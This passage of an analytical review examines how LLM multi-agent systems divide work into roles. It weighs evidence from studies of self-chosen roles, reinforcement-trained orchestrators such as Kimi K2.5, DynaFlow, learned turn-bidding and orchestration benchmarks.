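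Two further experiments would separate these causes. The coordinator could assign the roles and have the workers act one after another, or a designer could write the roles for a sequential team. The paper reports neither experiment, though it notes that working in sequence is slow. If every call took a minute, 16 agents working in sequence would need 16 minutes, while the coordinator's team would finish in about two.

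A smaller experiment comes closer to the question. Teams of eight agents worked either with fixed roles or with roles of their own choice:

| Model | Free roles | Fixed roles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.594 | 0.574 |
| GLM-5 | 0.519 | 0.574 |

When agents chose their own roles, Sonnet scored about a third of a point higher out of 16, while GLM-5 scored almost a whole point lower. Dochkina infers that self-organisation helps only models above some threshold of ability. This may be right, but two models are too few to establish a threshold, and the paper gives no significance test for either difference. On this evidence, a designer with a strong model would lose very little by assigning the roles.

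GLM-5's results are also the best argument against the paper's title. The model did worse when it could choose its roles freely, yet it gained 12% from the sequential protocol. Free choice therefore probably didn't cause that gain, and a likelier cause is that each agent could read the work of those before it.

Dochkina offers one more comparison in favour of self-chosen roles, but it is weak evidence because the experiments used different tasks and team sizes. Sonnet scored 0.689 with a fixed structure and fixed roles, and 0.875 under the sequential protocol. DeepSeek's score fell from 0.978 to 0.829.

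All these scores depend on a language model's judgement, and no person checked a sample of them. Dochkina accepts that such judges may prefer long answers, which could favour a team whose later members add to earlier members' work.

Agents that see earlier work can also carry its mistakes forward. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a sequential team estimating a probability. The later agents did not check the quality of the earlier evidence, and the team gave a confident answer that the evidence could not support.

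*MASLab* (2025) offers some independent support for the idea that weaker models need more structure. It tested AgentVerse, a system in which a model recruits a team for each task, using a fairly small model with 14 billion parameters. On two of three benchmarks, more than half of the failures were formatting errors. The model often could not write the list of recruits in the form the software required. A designer who writes the list in advance removes that step.

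### Job titles and behaviour

Dochkina's teams of eight agents produced 5,006 different role names, and teams of 64 produced 5,010. In ten multi-phase tasks, 16 copies of Sonnet used 115 role names. Dochkina takes this to mean that agents reinvent their specialisation for every task.

However, the count measures wording, so "API security reviewer" and "reviewer of API security" would count as two different roles even if the agents did the same work. In the ExRole experiments, Liu and colleagues moved roles between agents and found that behaviour followed the role. Dochkina did not report such a test.

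Sitting out a task is a clearer change in behaviour. Sonnet's agents did so in 8.6% of cases and GLM-5's in 0.8%. Dochkina interprets this as a sign that Sonnet is better at judging its own competence. The paper also claims that models below the threshold abstain too much, but GLM-5, its main example of such a model, abstained less than Sonnet.

*Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) directly measured the behaviour of seven different language models as they met in a group chat to plan a food delivery app with a budget of €50,000 and a deadline of three months. The two-line prompt gave each agent its own neutral nickname on one line and the others' nicknames on the other. It contained no roles or instructions about how to behave.

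Two other language models labelled all 13,786 messages from 208 runs, and El Kandoussi kept only the labels they agreed on. A person also checked 609 messages. The labels covered five habits: brief remarks without content, comments on the conversation itself, giving a task to a named agent, naming specific technologies, and agreeing with a named agent.

An agent's profile is made up of how often it showed each habit. El Kandoussi compared profiles by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two agents have the same mix of habits and 0 when they share none. For example, if one agent hands out tasks in 40% of its messages and agrees in 10%, while another does the reverse, their similarity is 0.08 / 0.17, or about 0.47.

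| Group | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Different models with neutral nicknames | 0.56 |
| Different models without the list of other agents | 0.56 |
| Different models without their own nickname | 0.68 |
| Different models under their real names | 0.77 |
| Copies of one model | 0.85 |
| Different models with an empty prompt | 0.89 |

Different models developed different habits without assigned roles. They behaved much more alike when both lines of the prompt were removed, but removing only one line made no statistically significant difference.

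El Kandoussi argues that the differences come from interaction, because 64.3% of messages in the groups showed at least one of the five habits, compared with 4.2% when an agent worked alone. This control is weaker than it looks, because an agent working alone has nobody to give a task to or agree with by name, so two of the habits could hardly occur. The differences may instead come from conversational styles that the models learned in training and that show up in groups.

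It is also doubtful that these profiles are roles. An agent that often hands out tasks resembles a manager, but nobody expects it to continue, and the group might not notice if it stopped. The study includes a small test of whether agents take over one another's work. One agent used a model that its host had withdrawn, so it returned only error messages. In 15 of 21 runs, no other agent reacted. In the other six, agents responded 13 times. Eight of these responses only mentioned the problem, two took over the missing agent's work and three redistributed it. A designer who needs failed agents to be replaced would be wise to write a rule for it.

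These findings also cast some doubt on Dochkina's thousands of roles, because her teams in the main comparison were copies of a single model, and El Kandoussi's copies behaved much alike. The two experiments are not directly comparable, though, because Dochkina's agents could read one another's finished work and had to choose a specialisation. El Kandoussi also tested copies of only one model and did not measure whether varied groups produced better plans.

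### Choosing is not learning

Each of Dochkina's agents read the task and the earlier contributions, wrote down a role and acted on it. The agents received no reward, and the model's parameters did not change during the experiment, so a poor choice of role was no less likely the next time. In ROMA and RODE, by contrast, rewards change the networks, so the agents keep what they have learned.

Some researchers use "learning" more broadly, which can cause confusion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing role for learning at inference time, that is, while a trained model is in use. In that sense, an agent learns something whenever it reads another agent's work. But evidence about such agents does not support the claim in the ROMA and RODE papers, which concerns roles that develop through training.

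Some systems fall in between. The shared protocol, in which agents could see which roles they and the others had taken in earlier tasks, scored lowest of the four. Hong and colleagues describe an addition to MetaGPT in which every agent reviews feedback from past projects and rewrites the constraints in its own prompt. The new text stays in place for later projects, so the role changes with experience, although the model does not.

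Self-chosen roles still answer part of the objection that designers may not know enough. The designer of a sequential team chooses the mission, the model and the speaking order, and the agents decide which roles exist, what they contain and who fills them. But the agents' knowledge comes largely from what people have written about their work. It should help with a legal review or a marketing plan, for which there are many human examples, but may help much less with a task that nobody has described, such as the battles in which ROMA's soldiers learned to divide their labour by trial and error. Developers can combine written knowledge with trial and error by training a language model on the results of its choices, as they have begun to do with orchestrators.

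## Orchestrators trained to create sub-agents

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning to train its language model Kimi K2.5 as an orchestrator. The model divides a task, writes a role for each sub-agent it creates, and runs many sub-agents at once. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes the training method, called Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) calls the model the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell products in which agents work in parallel, but Zhang found no public statement on whether they train models for this coordination.

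### How the orchestrator learns to delegate

The orchestrator can search the web and run code itself. It also has two tools for delegating. With one, it creates a sub-agent by writing a name and a system prompt that defines the sub-agent's "role, capabilities, and boundaries". With the other, it gives that sub-agent a piece of work. For a travel guide, it might write this:

```
create_subagent                                       (illustration)
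  name:            fact_checker
  system_prompt:   You check opening hours and prices on each museum's
                   own website. Do not rewrite the text.
assign_task
  agent:           fact_checker
  prompt:          Check the entries for the museums in Trento.
```

The system prompt serves the same purpose as a role description in MetaGPT, but no designer wrote it or saw it beforehand. Here too, nothing enforces the limits written in the prompt. Each sub-agent keeps its own working memory and sends one message back when it finishes.

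During training, the model attempts the same task several times, and the training software scores each attempt. Choices from attempts that scored above the average become more likely, and choices from the others less likely. If four attempts earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.5 and the last attempt counts as 0.3 above average. To encourage parallel work without asking for it in the prompts, the Kimi Team chose tasks that one agent would struggle to finish within the step limit, such as searching many unrelated sources or downloading many files.

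Only the orchestrator learns. The sub-agents run on an earlier version of the model with frozen parameters. The Kimi Team gives two reasons. First, when the final answer is wrong, the reward does not show whether the orchestrator divided the task badly or a sub-agent misread a web page. Freezing the sub-agents at least ensures that training changes only the orchestrator's behavior. Second, training is more stable because the orchestrator does not have to adjust to sub-agents that are also changing. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares the system to a football team in which only the coach trains.

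The Kimi Team began with small sub-agents for efficiency and later switched to larger ones, but froze both. The drawback of freezing them is that a sub-agent cannot learn to write reports that are more useful to its orchestrator.

### Three parts of the reward

The reward for an attempt has three parts:

`reward = λ₁ × parallelism + λ₂ × completion + performance`

The performance part of the reward measures the quality of the final result. If it were the only part, the orchestrator might learn to do everything itself, which the Kimi Team calls serial collapse. An orchestrator that hasn't yet learned to delegate may well get better results alone, and then it never practices delegating. The parallelism bonus counters this by rewarding it for creating sub-agents.

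That bonus invites a different trick, in which the orchestrator creates crowds of sub-agents without dividing the task sensibly. The completion bonus counters this by rewarding the share of subtasks that sub-agents finish. In the following invented example, both weights (λ₁ and λ₂) are 0.2, and all three strategies produce equally good answers:

| Strategy | Parallelism | Completion | Performance | Reward |
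|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Create 20 sub-agents that finish little | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.72 |
| Create 4 sub-agents that finish their work | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.90 |

Without the completion bonus, the second and third strategies would both earn 0.70. An orchestrator could still exploit the bonus by assigning trivial subtasks that always get finished. The Kimi Team limits this problem by reducing both weights to zero during training, so that the reward eventually depends only on performance.

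### Critical steps

The Kimi Team also limits how long an attempt may take, measured in critical steps. It divides an attempt into stages. In each stage, the orchestrator acts, usually in one step, and may start a group of sub-agents that work at the same time. The stage lasts as long as its slowest sub-agent:

`critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent)`

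Suppose the orchestrator takes one step and starts three sub-agents, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps. The critical path is 1 + 30 = 31 steps, although the team takes 1 + 10 + 12 + 30 = 53 steps in total. If the orchestrator had split the longest job evenly between two sub-agents, the total would still be 53, but the critical path would be 1 + 15 = 16 steps. The measure therefore rewards an even division of work.

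The definition makes sense if the orchestrator waits for the whole group before it continues. The second term must be zero in a stage without sub-agents, but the formula omits this condition. The formula also treats all steps as equally long, so the sub-agent with the most steps may not take the longest.

A bigger limitation is that critical steps don't measure the total amount of work. Adding twelve more sub-agents of 30 steps each would raise the total from 53 to 413 and leave the critical path at 31. The Kimi Team points out that such sub-agents bring little benefit under this measure, but they carry no penalty either, even though the extra computing costs money. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *E³-ORCH*, address this with a separate reward for keeping costs down. Their training software returns to the same point in a task, tries several plans from there, and favours the cheaper and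 more successful ones. Their orchestrator divides the work and assigns it to a fixed pool of agents, and it scored 0.7 to 3.8 points higher than the strongest rival methods.

### What the swarm gained

Moonshot calls the orchestrator and its sub-agents an agent swarm. The Kimi Team compared the swarm with a single K2.5 agent on three benchmarks. BrowseComp tasks involve finding facts that are hard to find online, and WideSearch tasks involve compiling large tables of information. Moonshot's own Swarm Bench includes mass downloading, reading more than 100 documents, and writing very long texts.

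| Benchmark | Single agent | Swarm | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 | 17.8 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 | 6.3 |
| Swarm Bench | 41.6 | 58.3 | 16.7 |

Much of the swarm's gain on BrowseComp comes from how memory was handled. The single agent failed automatically whenever its notes outgrew the amount of text the model can handle. When the Kimi Team let it discard old notes and continue, it scored 74.9, which reduces the swarm's lead to 3.5 points. A swarm has less trouble with memory because each sub-agent keeps its own notes, but it would have this advantage even if every sub-agent had the same role. The Swarm Bench result is also less surprising because Moonshot designed those tasks to reward parallel work.

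On WideSearch, the swarm reached a target score 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent, with the largest saving at the highest target. The technical report describes this as execution time, but the launch announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, describes it as a reduction in critical steps that translates into a shorter running time. It is therefore unclear how much of the saving was measured in elapsed time.

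Moonshot has not published the values of the two weights or what happens when one part of the reward is removed. More importantly, the technical report does not compare the trained orchestrator with an untrained one that has the same tools. Accuracy and parallelism both rose during training, but these gains do not show how much better the model became at dividing work.

### More sub-agents, but how many roles?

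At its launch in January 2026, K2.5 could direct up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls. According to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, K2.6 raised the limits in April to 300 sub-agents and more than 4,000 tool calls per task, and the swarm now runs on Kimi K3, released in July. Moonshot did not disclose how it changed the training for K2.6. In October it introduced K3.1 Pro, which *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes as a version of K3 with further training.

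Moonshot emphasises that the swarm has no predefined roles. However, many sub-agents can share one role. In one of the company's examples, 100 sub-agents do essentially the same job, each looking for the leading creators in a different YouTube niche. A better example of different roles is a team of 20 writers who each invent an ending for the novel *The Three-Body Problem*, one in the style of Virginia Woolf and another in the style of Kafka.

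In the technical report's most detailed example, a user asked K2.5 to analyse 24 hours of video from a computer game, stored in 32 files. The orchestrator created 32 sub-agents, one per file, and later nine more to cut out clips. In its recorded reasoning, the orchestrator cited an instruction file with a rule to use sub-agents in parallel for videos of 25 megabytes or more. The decision to divide the work in this case therefore followed a written rule, although no one had written the individual roles.

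### DynaFlow: writing the whole workflow

K2.5 creates its sub-agents through separate tool calls. In *DynaFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), the main agent instead writes a short program that sets out the sub-agents' roles, the order of their work and the information that passes between them. After the program runs, the main agent receives the results and can then answer or write another program. For a mathematics problem, one sub-agent might derive a formula while another tests it on small numbers.

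Li and colleagues trained the main agent by imitation rather than from rewards. They used example workflows produced by a stronger model, first 2,257 that had led to correct answers, then 712 that passed a stricter check. A language model rejected workflows in which the main agent presented an unsupported claim as a fact, pushed a checker towards the expected answer, or failed to pass on information that a later agent needed. The sub-agents stayed frozen, as in K2.5.

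DynaFlow with a compulsory workflow answered 88.1% of 688 questions correctly. The best rival method, a single agent that criticises and revises its own answers, got 77.2%. However, 71 of DynaFlow's 75 extra correct answers came from the 200 HotpotQA questions, where its agents could search the web and the rival could not. On the other 488 questions, which cover mathematics and science, DynaFlow got 439 right and the rival 435.

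Comparing the main agent before and after training gives a better idea of what it learned. These are its correct answers on the same 488 questions:

| Main agent | Answering directly | Using a workflow it wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 397 | 359 |
| Trained | 428 | 439 |

The untrained model did worse when it had to organise a team, which is a reason to be cautious about roles that models choose without training. After training, the team did slightly better than the model alone. Training also improved the model's direct answers, so it learned to solve problems better as well as to delegate. When the trained agent could choose whether to use a workflow, it answered 47% of all the questions without one and lost almost no accuracy, so it had also learned to recognise many questions that do not need a team.

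### Bidding for the next turn

A team can also learn to coordinate without an orchestrator. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) describes three agents that work towards making an iron pickaxe in Minecraft. The Logger gathers wood, the Miner digs for materials, and the Smith makes things. Designers chose these roles, and each agent first learned its own from demonstrations. Reinforcement learning then improved how the agents acted and taught them when to act.

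Before every turn, each agent bids a number to show how much it wants to act, and the highest bidder gets the turn. The bids also determine how the agents share credit for a reward:

```
value of a turn    = reward now + next bid × value of next turn
credit for a turn  = (1 − own bid) × value of the turn
```

In an invented example, the Logger, the Miner and the Smith act in that order with winning bids of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and the Smith earns a reward of 10. The Smith keeps 2 and passes 8 back to the Miner. The Miner keeps 3.2 and passes 4.8 to the Logger, which keeps 2.4. The remaining 2.4 goes to no one because nobody acted before the Logger. The Logger therefore gets some credit for a pickaxe it could not have made itself.

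To train the bidding, the software returns to an earlier turn, lets the second-highest bidder act instead, and plays on to the end. Reinforcement learning then makes the bid that led to the better outcome more likely. Around step 120, when the team should have had plenty of wood, this training reduced the Logger's share of turns from about 80% to 45% and raised the Miner's from 10% to 40%.

In 32 new game worlds, the trained agents earned an average reward of 41.5 with bidding, against 23.8 when they took turns in a fixed order. This comparison favours bidding because the agents had trained with it. But agents trained with fixed turns from the start did even worse, reaching about 15 in training by the time the bidding team had reached 42.

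Learned bidding clearly beats a fixed rotation, but a rotation is a poor design for this job because it gives the Smith a third of the turns even when there is nothing to make. Xu and colleagues did not test an easy-to-write rule such as "gather wood, then mine, and craft whenever the materials are ready". They did also test robots whose roles were turning, moving forward and stopping. These roles resemble the action sets in RODE, except that people chose them.

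### How well do models orchestrate?

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark that tests orchestration itself. It has 400 problems in eight tasks, including file downloads, finding the cause of a computer failure, and a treasure hunt that needs sub-agents with two different roles. The orchestrator has to create sub-agents and choose a language model for each from a common pool. It may not use tools or solve a problem alone.

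| Orchestrator | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 |

K2.5 came ninth out of ten, despite its special training. It ran more sub-agents at once than any other model, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with only a moderate number. K2.5 had apparently learned to work in parallel more thoroughly than it had learned when this helps. Its skill may also depend on the conditions it trained in, where its sub-agents were based on Kimi and it could use tools itself. It came second in two of the three tasks designed to test delegation, the treasure hunt and the diagnosis of failures, though no model scored above 11 in either. On the third, writing a review from several perspectives, five other orchestrators scored higher. Gao and colleagues did not test K2.6 or K3.

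Single agents averaged between 18 and 24, but most of them used weaker models than the orchestrators. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 33.1 as an orchestrator and 23.8 alone, but it did worse as an orchestrator on two of the eight tasks.

A language model also graded how well each orchestrator divided the task, delegated the parts and combined the results. The orchestrators were weakest at combining results. A good set of roles is therefore not enough, because the orchestrator still has to turn 30 partial reports into one answer. As of May 2026, Zhang had also found no reinforcement learning method that explicitly trained orchestrators to decide when to stop.

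### Learned roles against hand-designed ones

The trained systems differ in how much of the division of labour they learn:

| System | Which roles exist | What a role contains | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Learned from rewards | Learned from rewards | Learned from rewards, though all sub-agents use the same model |
| DynaFlow | Learned from examples | Learned from examples | Learned from examples, though all sub-agents use the same model |
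| E³-ORCH | Designers supply a pool of agents | Designers describe each agent's abilities | Learned from rewards |
| Bidding agents | Designers | Designers choose the job; training improves how the agent does it | Designers give each agent its role; training decides whose turn it is |

In K2.5 and DynaFlow, the orchestrator learns to invent roles and writes new ones for each task, whereas in ROMA training produces the roles themselves.

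None of these experiments compares a learned division of work with a careful design by hand. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AOrchestra*, come closer. Their orchestrator builds each sub-agent from an instruction, selected background information, a set of tools and a language model. They argue that a fixed set of sub-agents cannot cover every subtask that comes up and takes too much engineering, which is close to the objection in the ROMA and RODE papers. One of their rivals is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, whose sub-agents they describe as typically fixed specialists that people have to design. The table gives the percentage of tasks each system solved on the first attempt:

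| System and model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) |
|---|---|---|
| AOrchestra, Gemini 3 Flash | 52.9 | 82 |
| Claude Code, Gemini 3 Flash | 32.9 | 22 |
| Simple single agent, Gemini 3 Flash | 28.6 | 64 |
| AOrchestra, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.7 | 70 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.3 | 25 |
| Simple single agent, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.0 | 63 |

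AOrchestra won every comparison, but Claude Code's scores for repairing software were far below those of a simple single agent with the same model. Fixed roles are unlikely to explain such a large gap, so something else in the set-up probably lowered Claude Code's scores. On the command-line tasks with Claude Haiku, where Claude Code did better than the single agent, AOrchestra's lead was only 1.4 points. The orchestrator in these tests had no special training, so it chose roles itself rather than learning them. In a separate test, training it on expert examples raised its score on GAIA, a set of general research questions, by 11.5 points.

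Testing K2.5's trained orchestrator directly against predefined roles would be fairly inexpensive. For WideSearch, a person could write two roles in advance, a researcher for each part of the table and a checker for the whole, and give them the same frozen model and step limits as K2.5's sub-agents. The Kimi Team's single-agent comparison cannot show whether the trained orchestrator would outperform these roles.
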